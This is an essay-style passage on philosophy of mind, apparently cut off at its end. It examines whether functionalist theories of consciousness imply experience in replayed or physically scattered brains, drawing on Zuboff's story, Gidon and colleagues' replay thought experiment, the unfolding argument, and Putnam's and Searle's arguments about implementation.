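# Whether functionalist theories of consciousness imply experience in replayed or physically scattered systems

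## Functionalist theories of consciousness and the cases that test them

Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. A state is pain because of its causes and effects, regardless of whether it occurs in nerve tissue or silicon. Several leading scientific theories of consciousness are functionalist, including global workspace theory and higher-order theory.

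Critics argue that functionalism commits its supporters to conscious experience in some very odd systems. Suppose a machine records the activity of every neuron in someone's brain and later forces the same neurons through the same activity again. Or suppose someone takes the brain apart and spreads its neurons across the world. If experience depends only on what the neurons do, and they still do what they did before, the experience would seem to remain. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) reworks an argument of this kind from Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981) in terms of modern neuroscience. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as neurons doing the same thing, and on whether the theories in question cover such systems at all.

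### Experience, causal roles and materials

Consciousness here means experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. A system has an experience when there is something it is like for that system to be in a state. The sting you feel when you pinch the back of your hand is an experience. The process that works out the shape of a cup from the light on your retina is also mental in a broad sense, but there is nothing it is like to undergo it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, introduces the notion through examples of this sort and argues that examples are enough. Researchers agree on no definition by measurement, by component concepts, or by causes and effects. Defining experience by its causes and effects would make functionalism true by stipulation, so the cases of replayed or scattered systems would test a choice of words instead of a substantive claim about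 experience.

More exactly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) puts the doctrine, a state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, to other mental states and to behaviour settle which mental state it is. Poison is a good everyday parallel. Arsenic and the toxin of a death cap have little chemistry in common, and both are poisons because of what they tend to do to whoever swallows them. Pain, on a deliberately simple functionalist account, is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and which tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. The philosopher David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to write such an account without using any mental word:

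∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

The letters y, z and w stand for the belief, the desire and the anxiety. A creature is in pain if it has states that interact in this way and is in the state corresponding to x. This definition therefore requires states that interact, and it describes their interaction as a set of tendencies, which concern what would happen as well as what does happen. Much of the dispute over replayed brains is about how strictly to apply these two requirements.

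If only the functional role matters, different materials can fill it. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and the familiar example is a chess program that runs equally well on a phone and on a laptop with quite different chips. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes the relation as one-many, since a single type of mental state, such as pain, might go with one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot. Schwitzgebel gives the usual argument for it. Octopuses plausibly feel pain, and their nervous systems are very unlike ours, so pain cannot depend too delicately on the details of the tissue. There are practical limits, since some materials, such as plaster of Paris, could not be arranged to produce humanlike behaviour.

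Thought experiments about multiple realizability usually change a system's material while preserving the causal relations between its parts. Zenon Pylyshyn, for instance, imagined gradually replacing neurons with microchips that had the same function. Gidon and colleagues point out that replay does the opposite, keeping the neurons but removing the causal relations between them. The functionalist view that a mind can be made of different materials therefore does not, by itself, determine whether a replayed system has experience.

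### Bare, computational and digital computational functionalism

"Functionalism" covers positions of quite different strength. In the post *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Schwitzgebel separates three.

Bare functionalism holds, without further conditions, that whatever plays the causal role of pain is pain. Internal organization counts as well as outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel thinks a system that chose every response from a lookup table listing the right output for every possible input history would probably be too unlike us inside. A system that divides the visual scene into objects, stores long-term memories, combines words by a grammar and monitors its own body, goals and mental states is probably similar enough. Functionalists tend not to be more precise than that, and their standard of similarity has to be somewhat loose because no two materials respond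 identically to every disturbance.

Computational functionalism adds that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. Opponents of computational theories point out that a computer model of an oven cooks no turkey, and a bare functionalist can agree with them. If screaming and avoidance belong to the role of pain, then a system with no tendency to scream or avoid anything is not in pain, just as a substance with no tendency to sicken anyone is not a poison. A computational functionalist must instead hold that the same computation brings the same mental life, whatever its inputs and outputs. The two positions also differ about what matters inside the system, because not every causal relation is a computation. On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account, a system computes only when it manipulates, according to rules, variables defined by their degrees of freedom (0 or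 1, say) and not by their physical make-up. A bare functionalist may hold that some causal relations that don't meet this definition matter to the mind.

Digital computational functionalism adds that the relevant computation is digital, the kind that Turing's theory describes and ordinary computers carry out. It does not cover analog computation or any other nondigital computation that brains may perform.

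The distinction between bare and computational functionalism matters most for cases of brains in pieces. A bare functionalist can object that a heap of neurons with no body attached lacks the concrete inputs and outputs that pain requires, but a computational functionalist would need a different objection. Digital computation is barely relevant to these cases, since the parts are real neurons. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction, noting that an argument against computational functionalism can leave open whether digital machines could be conscious. So even if replay did count against computational functionalism, bare functionalism could still be true.

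### Global workspace theory and higher-order theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed it into a hypothesis about neurons. On this theory, most mental work is done by specialized processes that run largely on their own, such as those that turn sounds into words or the intention to type a word into finger movements. A content becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that makes it available to many such processes at once, including memory, planning and speech. This is called global broadcast. Dehaene restates the neuronal version in Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, a joint paper in which proponents of five theories each set out their own. In this version, broadcast comes with ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining spread of activity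 among neurons whose long axons link prefrontal, parietal and other areas. The activity then lasts for about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Information stays unconscious if it exists only in the strengths of synapses, or if the firing that carries it is too weak or too brief to cause ignition. The workspace handles one content at a time, though that content may have many features, such as a speaker's face, voice and words. Dehaene describes consciousness as a computational property and holds that machines could in principle have the same architecture.

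Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if one is in some way aware of being in it, an idea the philosopher David Rosenthal made central. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* uses the usual name for this idea, the Transitivity Principle, and lists absent-minded driving among the standard illustrations. The driver sees the road well enough to steer, without being aware of seeing it. Seeing the road is a first-order state, directed at the world. A higher-order state that represents this first-order state would make it conscious. The higher-order state need not itself be conscious. Versions of the theory differ over how much the higher-order state contributes. For the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, it has the limited role of distinguishing reliable sensory signals from noise, while the first-order state supplies the content. For the philosopher Richard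 Brown, the higher-order state determines the whole experience, and the first-order state it seems to represent need not exist. Stephen Fleming, who speaks for these theories in the joint paper, adds that a first-order state may be broadcast quite widely and still be unconscious, and he sees this as the point where they start to diverge from the workspace account.

In the same paper the proponents enter "functionalism" as the metaphysical commitment of both theories.

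### Theories of any system and theories of people

Accepting functionalism does not by itself commit anyone to a view about scattered neurons, because a functionalist theory may cover only humans. For example, finding that experience accompanies global broadcast in humans would leave open whether it does so in other systems. Defenders of a theory have to call a strange system conscious only if the theory gives a sufficient condition for experience in every possible system, such as having global broadcast, and the strange system meets that condition.

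The evidence comes almost entirely from humans and other vertebrates such as monkeys. Schwitzgebel argues against both theories that even perfect evidence that broadcast and experience coincide in every vertebrate would not show that they coincide everywhere, because vertebrates may meet some further condition, perhaps a biological one, that nobody has varied. He also doubts that analyzing the concept of experience could show this, since experience outside the workspace seems at least conceivable.

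Some defenders nonetheless make the universal claim, or come near it. Dehaene, Lau and Sid Kouider argued in 2017 that fairly simple changes to a self-driving car could give it the architecture of consciousness. Mudrik and colleagues record a demand that computational theories describe the relevant computations, and the level of detail at which they count, so that consciousness should arise in any system that implements them. A theory that met this demand would give a fully sufficient condition for consciousness. But in the same discussion Dehaene conceded that no current theory, including his own, is developed enough to be called a theory, and he suggested the more modest terms "framework" or "hypothesis".

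Universal claims about what is sufficient for consciousness can have implausible consequences for ordinary computers as well as scattered brains. If representing one's own processing were enough, a computer that reads its own memory might qualify, in which case most computers would already be conscious. Schwitzgebel calls this the problem of minimal instantiation. Higher-order theorists can answer that this is the wrong kind of self-representation, that it represents the wrong kind of thing, or that consciousness needs something more. Or they can accept that consciousness is far more common than people think. A functionalist can give much the same replies about a replayed brain, but each needs a reason beyond the wish to avoid the result.

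Rosenthal's principle contains the words "only if", so *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* classes it as a necessary condition. A necessary condition can show that a system lacks experience, but not that it has experience. To conclude that any strange system has experience, a higher-order theorist must add that the right higher-order state is also sufficient.

### Four cases

The thought experiments vary whether the parts of the brain are close together or far apart, and whether they still affect one another or only replay a recording. Combining these two variables gives four cases.

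| | Parts still affect one another | Parts merely replayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts together** | Ordinary brain | Replay in place |
| **Parts scattered** | Scattered interacting system | Scattered replay |

In an *ordinary brain*, one neuron's firing helps make the next one fire. In *replay in place*, the neurons stay in the skull with their connections intact, but a device makes each one repeat its own recorded activity and overrides any signals from its neighbours. The pattern of firing is the same as before, but each neuron now fires because of the device rather than its neighbours.

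In a *scattered interacting system*, the neurons are far apart but still influence one another. Each neuron might sit in its own dish in a different city, with a radio link that delivers its old neighbours' signals at the times they would have arrived in the skull. A change to the input then spreads through the system just as it would have in the skull. In *scattered replay*, the neurons are also far apart, but nothing connects them, and each runs through its own recording.

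Distinguishing the four cases matters because the most striking one, scattered replay, differs from an ordinary brain in two ways. The neurons are far apart, and they no longer influence one another. If someone finds it absurd that such a collection should see green, we can't tell from that reaction alone whether they are responding to the distances, the missing influence, or both. Gidon and colleagues use "scattered brain" to mean neurons under replay, so a conclusion about that brain does not carry over to scattered neurons that still exchange signals by radio.

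### Permitting experience and implying it

A theory *permits* experience in a system if the theory and a complete description of the system together do not rule out that the system has experience. It *implies* experience if the two together entail that the system has experience. A theory can permit experience in a system without implying it, and only what it implies counts as one of its commitments.

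A theory permits experience in any system where it does not rule experience out. The theory of tides permits experience in a scattered brain because it has no bearing on the question. A theory restricted to human beings permits experience in anything that is not human, and a theory made up only of necessary conditions permits it in any system that meets them. So it is no objection to a theory that it permits experience in a strange case. The charge that functionalism leads to absurdity requires functionalism to imply experience in the strange case, so that a functionalist who denies it contradicts their own theory.

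Gidon and colleagues make a stronger claim about some theories than about others. They write that theories that specify the neurobiological mechanism in detail are, without additional assumptions, "forced to conclude" that scattered brains are conscious. They write only that nothing inherent to global workspace and higher-order theories "would prohibit" a disconnected or scattered brain from being conscious. They then ask what could justify an extra assumption that rules such brains out. This is a fair question, but a theory can allow for consciousness in these brains without implying it.

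To establish that a functionalist theory implies experience in a strange system, and does not merely permit it, a critic has to show that the theory gives a sufficient condition for experience in any system and that the strange system meets that condition. For replay in place, the critic must show that a brain whose neurons no longer drive one another still performs global broadcast, or still has a state that represents another of its states, rather than merely repeating the firing pattern that accompanied these when the recording was made.

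## The replay experiment and what it claims about functionalism

The idea of a replayed and scattered brain comes from Zuboff's short story *The Story of a Brain*, in which a disease is destroying all of a rich young man's body except his nervous system. His scientist friends keep his brain alive in a nutrient bath and use electrodes to produce the patterns of firing that would normally accompany pleasant situations, such as peering through a hole in a frozen pond. They all accept what they call the neural theory of experience, according to which the pattern of activity in a person's nervous system determines whether he has an experience and what it is like. They disagree about whether the firing causes the experience or is the experience, but the difference doesn't matter for their purposes.

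### From one bath to billions

One night a drunken watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends want to carry on at once, so they look for a way to send impulses across the gap. They consider wires, but impulses would take slightly longer over wires than in the intact brain, and the delay would garble the overall pattern. Radio has the same problem. One friend then suggests replacing transmission with a cartridge for each hemisphere, programmed to deliver exactly the impulses that hemisphere would have received from the other, at exactly the right moments. The two halves can now go to separate laboratories on different sides of town.

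From there the friends drop one condition after another. Since the halves no longer affect each other, it seems not to matter whether they run at the same time, so one laboratory can play its half of the pattern today and the other its half tomorrow. Later generations keep dividing the pieces so that more people can join in. After ten centuries every neuron sits in its own bath, with its own cartridge and attendant. By then the attendants have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, though none of them has thought about why order should matter if distance and causal connection don't.

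A worrier named Cassander objects at each of the early stages. He suggests that being close together and causing one another's activity may be part of what neurons need to produce a whole-brain experience, not just the usual means of getting them to fire in the right pattern. His colleagues keep answering that nothing inside a hemisphere registers whether an impulse came from the other half or from a cartridge. They add that if someone connected the pieces to a mouth, it would report the same enjoyment as before.

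This answer counts equally against the conditions that the friends want to keep. A single neuron can't register the order in which other neurons fire, or even whether other neurons exist. Two later thinkers in the story, both called Spoilar, work this out. One realizes that a single neuron could stand in for every neuron of its type. If order is irrelevant too, then firing one neuron of each type once would provide the physical basis of every possible experience, and ordinary heads do that all the time. The other notices that the attendants' heads already contain, at any moment, all the firing that the program calls for, so the baths are unnecessary.

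Zuboff concludes that if so little physical activity is enough for any experience, people can't treat their experiences as evidence that they have heads with neurons inside. But the neural theory rests on that kind of evidence, so it undermines itself unless it includes at least some of Cassander's conditions. The story leaves open which ones. A reader could require causal connection but not proximity, and so accept a scattered system whose parts interact while rejecting scattered replay. The friends pass over this option quickly, giving up on wires and radio only because of the delay.

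The neural theory is also not functionalist, because it makes experience depend on a pattern of firing, regardless of what causes the pattern.

### Recording a participant who sees green

Gidon and colleagues replace the cartridges with extrapolated versions of techniques neuroscientists already use on single cells. Their working hypothesis is that consciousness is caused by action potentials, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to one another. A participant looks at a green light and presses a button when she consciously sees it, while an apparatus records every action potential in every neuron of her brain. Nobody can make such a complete recording yet. The largest electrode array they cite has 65,536 channels, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. They then describe three manipulations and ask after each whether she still experiences green.

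A voltage clamp is an amplifier that measures a neuron's voltage and injects whatever current is needed to bring it to a prescribed value. Physiologists have used the technique to replay a recorded spike at the squid giant synapse, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original spike. In the first step of the thought experiment, the replay step, every neuron in the participant's brain has a clamp that replays that neuron's own recording. The clamps override any input from other neurons, so the synapses still work but don't affect firing. The motor neurons fire as recorded too, so her finger presses the button.

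If we answer that she does not see green, we have to give up the working hypothesis, because the same firing has occurred once with the experience and once without it. Gidon and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, since many neuroscientists take firing to be central to consciousness. If we answer that she does see green, we go on to the next step.

A functionalist can deny that the replay produces experience without conceding much. The replayed activity is identical to the original only under a description that lists which neurons fired and when, and omits what made them fire. On a functionalist view, what made them fire could matter, so rejecting the hypothesis about action potentials does not mean rejecting functionalism.

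In the second step, which blocks the synapses, Gidon and colleagues suppose that the receiving side of every synapse in the brain has light-sensitive receptors. Shining light on the brain closes them, so that no neuron can influence another, and switching the light off restores the connections. This would drastically change the firing in an ordinary brain, but it changes nothing under replay because the clamps already determine every spike. The connections to the spinal cord stay open, and the participant presses the button again.

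Someone who said "yes" to step 1 and says "no" here must explain how blocking signals that had no effect on the firing could remove the experience. They would probably have to say that the chemistry of the synapse matters in its own right. Even so, in the neuroscientist Anna Schapiro's informal Twitter poll on a similar scenario, 70 percent of respondents thought the experience would survive replay, and only 28 percent thought it would also survive blocked synapses. The respondents were self-selected, and SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain*, a blog post that reports the poll, gives no sample size.

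Surgeons who treat epilepsy sometimes remove part of the temporal cortex, and many neurons in the removed tissue can live for a couple of days. In step 3 of the thought experiment, surgeons cut out the participant's visual cortex, with much less damage than present methods cause. The replay continues in both pieces, first with the visual cortex left in place and then with it somewhere else. A reader who says that the experience stops at the cut must explain why cutting ends it when the light did not. A reader who says that it stops only when the tissue is moved must hold that distance matters, which raises the odd question whether a larger brain has different experiences merely because its regions are further apart. A reader who still says "yes" has no reason to change that answer after further cuts, and enough cuts produce scattered replay, in which every neuron is separated from the others.

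The order of these steps improves on Zuboff's story. In the story, scientists remove the causal connection between two halves and then between smaller and smaller pieces, so the pieces lose their influence on each other and their proximity at the same time. Gidon and colleagues remove all influence between neurons before moving anything, so a reader can object to that loss without having to think about distance.

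They add that the argument need not be limited to action potentials. The experimenter could also record and replay changes in calcium concentration, the release of neurotransmitters, or the activity of glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain. This addresses the objection that the experience may depend on some neglected process inside the cells, but not the objection that it depends on neurons influencing each other, because a device that makes a neuron fire replaces the influence of other neurons on it.

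### What each theory is supposed to say about the replay

Gidon and colleagues go through a range of theories and ask at which step, if any, the participant would lose her experience.

| Theory | What experience depends on | Verdict of Gidon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | Firing of particular neurons | Remains through all three steps |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between areas of cortex | Nothing suggests a loss at any step |
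| Zeki's theory of micro-consciousness | Activity at separate sites in the brain | Removed visual cortex may experience green by itself, and nothing found to stop scattered parts from combining |
| Dendritic integration theory | Top-down signals combining with others inside certain cortical neurons | Undecided |
| Global neuronal workspace theory | Global broadcast | No necessary conflict with experience at step 1, and nothing that prohibits it later |
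| Higher-order theory | Higher-order states | Same as for the workspace |
| Searle's biological naturalism | The right causal powers of living tissue, not further specified | Undecided, though experience may survive step 1 |
| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electromagnetic field | Remains at steps 1 and 2, may be lost at step 3 |
| Integrated information theory | Possible causes and effects among the parts | Lost at step 1 |

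The electromagnetic theories imply that consciousness is lost at step 3, because cutting and moving tissue changes the shape of the field, whereas replay and blocked synapses supposedly leave it unchanged. The scattered brain is therefore not a problem for these theories, but they imply that the brain under replay in place should be conscious.

Integrated information theory most clearly implies that replay produces no experience. It measures consciousness by a quantity, φ, that reflects how far the parts of a system, taken as a whole, constrain one another's possible past and future states. Under replay, the device blocks all interaction between the neurons, so Gidon and colleagues conclude that the experience is already gone at step 1, even though every synapse still works. *Consciousness* (2014), an exposition of the theory, gives similar reasoning for a network in which signals run only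 forward. The network's inputs come from outside it and its outputs never return to affect its own elements, so it lacks the internal causes and effects that the theory requires.

On this theory, a system's activity is a poor guide to its experience. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a system whose state never changes may have an experience, perhaps one of "pure presence", provided its parts have the right causal powers over one another. A nearly inactive brain might therefore be conscious. A brain might also repeat every spike of a vivid experience without being conscious.

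The verdict on recurrent processing theory is more doubtful than it looks in the table. Victor Lamme, who proposed the theory, links consciousness to feedback from higher to lower areas of cortex. Gidon and colleagues argue that *if* the role of feedback is to make certain neurons fire, a device could make them fire instead. But Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, describe the same theory as one on which consciousness depends only on how neurons interact. On that reading, replay removes the interactions the theory requires, and the experience ends at step 1, as it does for integrated information theory. The two readings differ on whether feedback matters for the firing it produces or for its own sake, and the replay experiment can't settle that question.

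Gidon and colleagues write that global workspace and higher-order theories "do not necessarily conflict" with the idea that replay generates consciousness at step 1, and they expect that supporters of these theories might be more sceptical about steps 2 and 3. They therefore claim only that these theories permit experience under replay. SelfAwarePatterns, writing about the preprint, took them to mean that both theories are committed to experience at every step, but the published wording doesn't support that reading.

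Their argument for even the weaker claim is that the device could exactly replay the patterns of global broadcast, ignition and higher-order processing. Nobody disputes this, but it does not show that a pattern of firing that accompanied broadcast is itself broadcast. At least one functionalist theory rejects that idea. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) excludes replays of recorded sequences because they have too few counterfactuals.

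The same three researchers later came close to this position. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) describe their earlier argument as a *reductio ad absurdum* of the view that brain activity causes consciousness. But they also use a small simulated network to argue that replay reduces a computation to one fixed sequence, and that a functionalist should therefore expect replay to alter the experience. If so, the scattered brain is an absurd consequence of tying experience to activity, and a computational functionalist has reason to reject the argument at step 1.

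### Hearts, stomachs and loudspeakers

Gidon and colleagues compare the brain with other organs to make a conscious replay more plausible. Searle, who argued that running a program could never be enough for a mind, remarked that nobody digests a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. This objection doesn't apply to replay, which uses the original tissue. If a device forced the cells of a stomach to repeat their recorded contractions and secretions, the stomach would digest food. Heart muscle cells would go on pumping blood if each followed its own recording, even though none was triggering the next. The comparison suggests that replayed neurons could also go on producing experience.

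The claim about the heart is right. Pumping is something the heart does to blood, and it depends on the forces the muscle exerts from moment to moment. A contraction pushes just as hard whether a neighbouring cell or an electrode triggers it.

But the heart also does things that replay doesn't preserve. Its cells normally coordinate the beat by triggering one another, and it speeds up when the body needs more blood. Under replay, the cells would still contract in a coordinated way, but they wouldn't trigger one another, and the heart wouldn't speed up if its owner ran upstairs. The analogy doesn't establish whether experience is more like pumping or more like coordinating. To conclude that replayed neurons produce experience, one has to assume that experience is a product of activity, as blood flow is a product of contraction, whereas functionalists think that having an experience is a matter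 of how a system is organized.

Gidon and colleagues allow that experience might require cause and effect between the parts, though they suggest that this would be a peculiarity of brains and consciousness. But other things require it too. Suppose someone records both sides of a telephone call and plays them back through two loudspeakers with the original timing. Every word comes out in the right order, but what comes out of one loudspeaker has no effect on what comes out of the other. Conversations, negotiations and games of chess all depend on what responds to what, and it isn't special pleading to say that experience does too. The analogy works much better against someone who thinks that neurons give off experience as glands secrete hormones.

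Their argument about meaning relies on a similar assumption. Critics of computer simulations often object that a computer's symbols mean something only to an outside interpreter, whereas neural activity is meaningful to the brain itself. Gidon and colleagues reply that replayed firing must also be meaningful to the brain, since it exactly copies meaningful activity. This follows if the meaning lies in the firing alone. But perhaps a neuron's firing represents green because green light causes it and other neurons respond accordingly. A copy without those relations could then be meaningless to the brain.

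### Whether the experiment could decide anything

Gidon and colleagues call the replay "a plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out whether consciousness depends on neural activity or on cause and effect between neurons. They compare it to a lesion experiment in which the experimenter removes causal influence instead of tissue. In a real lesion experiment, the evidence is a patient's failure to report something. Under replay, the device moves the participant's finger whether she sees green or sees nothing, and it forces her brain activity to match the first time, so both hypotheses predict the same movement and the same brain measurements.

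Asking her afterwards wouldn't settle the question, even if she remembered seeing the light. With the synapses intact, the replayed firing might strengthen them much as the original firing did, and leave her with such a memory. SelfAwarePatterns thinks that some memory is possible at step 1 but not once the synapses stop transmitting. But the firing would leave the same physical trace whether or not she experienced anything during the replay, and a reader commenting on the blog post compares the procedure to implanting a false memory.

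Reports normally count as evidence of experience, but the button press during the replay does not. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) proposes three minimal conditions for inferring an experience from a report. There must be no reason to suspect that the person is lying or hiding something, the mechanisms that connect experience to behaviour must be reliable, and the system must resemble us in relevant ways, such as its brain structure and information processing. The button press fails the second condition, because the recording has replaced whatever connection there was between seeing green and pressing the button.

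This also means that the press can't refute a theory that denies the experience. According to *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), falsifying a theory of consciousness means finding a mismatch between its predictions and the experiences that people report. Integrated information theory predicts no experience during the replay, and the participant "reports" one, but this shouldn't count as a mismatch because the experimenter wrote the report in advance.

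Whether experience survives replay has practical consequences, even though no test exists. Gidon and colleagues point out that if it does, replaying the neural activity of agony in an animal would require welfare protections. If it doesn't, replay would act as a powerful anaesthetic that leaves the brain active. The animal's cries would not show which view is right. Partial replay is more promising as an experiment because someone with a visual prosthesis, for example, still has enough of the brain outside the replay to give an honest report.

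### The unfolding argument

Similar worries about testing arise for systems that respond normally to every input. A recurrent network contains loops, so a unit's activity can affect that same unit later, while signals in a feed-forward network travel only one way. Doerig and colleagues start from the mathematical result that a feed-forward network can approximate the behaviour of any recurrent network to any desired accuracy, usually with many more neurons. They call the conversion unfolding, and one can picture it as laying out successive moments of the loop as successive layers of a longer network. This requires a limit on how many moments the computation may take.

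A tiny example in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows how two systems can match from the outside and differ inside. In one network, each of four unreliable units reads the other three. In the other, the units form a chain, and each unit after the first copies the unit before it correctly with probability 0.697. The input is the state of the first unit, and the output comes two steps later. In the chain, the output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong:

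0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578

The recurrent network's reliabilities are chosen to give the same probability as the chain's. The two networks have identical input–output laws from all 16 starting states, so nobody could tell them apart just by setting the input and reading the output. Yet φ is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain.

Doerig and colleagues turn this into an argument against what they call causal structure theories, on which a system is conscious if and only if its parts interact in a certain way. Integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory are their main examples. The argument has four premises:

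1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these are based on subjects' reports.
2. For any recurrent system there are feed-forward systems with the same input–output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input–output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
4. Researchers can't treat brain activity as an indicator of consciousness in advance, because its relation to consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

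If defenders of a causal structure theory accept that the unfolded system could be conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no possible experiment supports the denial, and Doerig and colleagues say that this puts the theory outside science. They give the example of a patient whose surgeons replace the recurrent sound-processing areas of her brain with a feed-forward implant that turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes. She describes the rain and the music just as she did before. Experimenters who stimulate her brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses also find no difference, because Doerig and colleagues count such interventions as further inputs.

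Supporters of integrated information theory had accepted the mathematical point years earlier. *Consciousness* describes a "perfect" zombie, a feed-forward copy of a human brain that would pass for a person but have no experience. The argument over unfolding is therefore about what the mathematical point implies for testing.

Unlike a replayed brain, an unfolded brain can still respond to new input. If both are shown a red light, the unfolded brain will report red, but the replayed participant will press the button for green because the recording contains nothing else. Unfolding changes the wiring but preserves a whole range of responses. Replay in place loses that range, even though it leaves the wiring intact. Someone could therefore accept everything that Doerig and colleagues say about unfolding and still deny that a replayed brain experiences anything.

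They also intend the argument to favour functionalism. They say it does not apply to a theory such as global workspace theory, which requires a function rather than a particular pattern of connections. To illustrate this, they sketch a feed-forward workspace in which each layer copies its content to the next, so that other processes can access the content at any stage. If a workspace theorist insisted that recurrence itself was essential, the theory would become a causal structure theory and the argument would apply to it.

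One reply is that the argument excludes the most relevant evidence from the start. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, defend causal structure theories along these lines. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being when comparing a human with a black box that behaves the same way. Usher and colleagues develop this point into an objection to premise 4. Each of us knows from our own case that an awake person looking attentively at a bright, unmasked picture will see it. Researchers can therefore disrupt recurrent processing in an area of their own brains, say with magnetic pulses, and notice whether their experience changes. That would give them evidence about recurrence in humans without assuming any theory of consciousness.

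This seems a good answer for humans, because it shows how recurrence could gain support as a condition of human experience. But it seems a poor answer for unfolded brains, since applying that condition to a feed-forward system that talks just like us is an extrapolation. Usher and colleagues accept something like this limit and recommend testing theories on humans rather than on systems very different from us.

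Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, respond that appealing to one's own experience makes matters worse. If φ could vary while everything a person reports stays the same, experience has no influence on reports, and nobody can trust what people say about their experiences, including what they say in support of integrated information theory. Zuboff similarly objected that accepting the neural theory destroys the evidence for it. Anyone who believes that replay is conscious has a similar problem, because an experience during step 2 would not affect anything the participant does or remembers.

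The other main reply is that the argument would rule out too many theories. *Falsification and consciousness* extends the reasoning beyond integrated information theory and concludes that, on a widespread assumption about experiments, most current theories are already false. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) answers that this result follows trivially from how the argument defines independence, and proves that one class of functionalist theories is safe from such substitutions. The paper leaves open whether the leading functionalist theories belong to that class.

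Usher and colleagues think that functionalists can't dismiss a theory of consciousness as unscientific for depending on wiring that behaviour doesn't determine, because behaviour doesn't determine the algorithm either. If a procedure computes an output from a number, adding 7 to the number and subtracting it again before the procedure runs gives a different algorithm with the same behaviour, and there are infinitely many such variants. More seriously, a lookup table could give the same answers as a system with a global workspace. If theories that go beyond behaviour are unscientific, then so is the theory that consciousness requires a workspace, which leaves only something close to behaviourism.

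Herzog and colleagues reply, in a passage that Usher and colleagues quote, that if the workspace is defined in functional terms, the lookup table has one too. Usher and colleagues can't see why two such different procedures should count as the same algorithm. Their doubt seems reasonable, since looking up an answer doesn't obviously make anything available to memory or planning. If giving the right response to every input is enough, the table qualifies, but the replayed brain doesn't because it gives only one response. If the steps in between also matter, the replayed brain would still need one neuron's activity to lead to another's. It would qualify only on a third standard, under which the firing pattern of a single run is enough.

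## What a system must do to count as performing a function

Whether a replayed brain performs global broadcast, or any other function, depends on whether going through the recorded firing is enough to perform it. Philosophers mostly discuss this question for computations. They say that a physical system *implements* a computation when it really carries that computation out. The simplest account of implementation requires only a mapping between the computation's states and the system's physical states, such that whenever the computation moves from one state to the next, the system moves between the corresponding physical states.

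Replay in place passes this test, but so does almost everything else. In the case of replay, we can pair each pattern of firing with the computational state that went with it in the original run, and the two sequences will match.

### Rocks and walls

In his early version of functionalism, Hilary Putnam identified mental states with the states of an abstract machine. In 1988 he turned against the idea, arguing that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, which includes any ordinary object.

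Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof. Take a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and let s₁ stand for all the physical conditions it passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on up to s₇. Putnam assumes that none of these conditions ever recurs, because radiation from a changing environment keeps reaching the rock and altering it slightly. Now define two new states:

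a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

If we pair a with A and b with B, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a over the seven minutes, just as the machine goes through ABABABA. A more complicated machine would only require more intervals and longer lists. So if implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation of a theory of mind.

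In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle similarly argued that, on the usual definition of running a program, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. On that definition, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

Chalmers doubts that we can reject states like a and b as artificial, because nobody seems to have an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would exclude the right cases, and whether something has a mind should be an objective matter.

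A critic who argues that a replayed brain performs the original computation because the same states occur in the same order is using an account on which the rock performs it too. Functionalists have good reason, independent of replay, to reject that account. The critic might answer that the replayed brain has a better claim than the rock, since its neurons are in the same physical states as before and nobody needs to construct an odd list to find the match. That is true, but the answer relies on the states being of the same physical kind, and functionalists deny that physical kind matters in itself.

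### Every state and every input

Chalmers thinks the trouble lies in how we understand "if". The statement "if the rock is in state a, it moves to state b" may only report what happened between 12:00 and 12:07, or it may mean that the rock would move to b however it came to be in a. Chalmers calls the second kind of statement a strong conditional, and argues that implementation requires the reliable connection it expresses.

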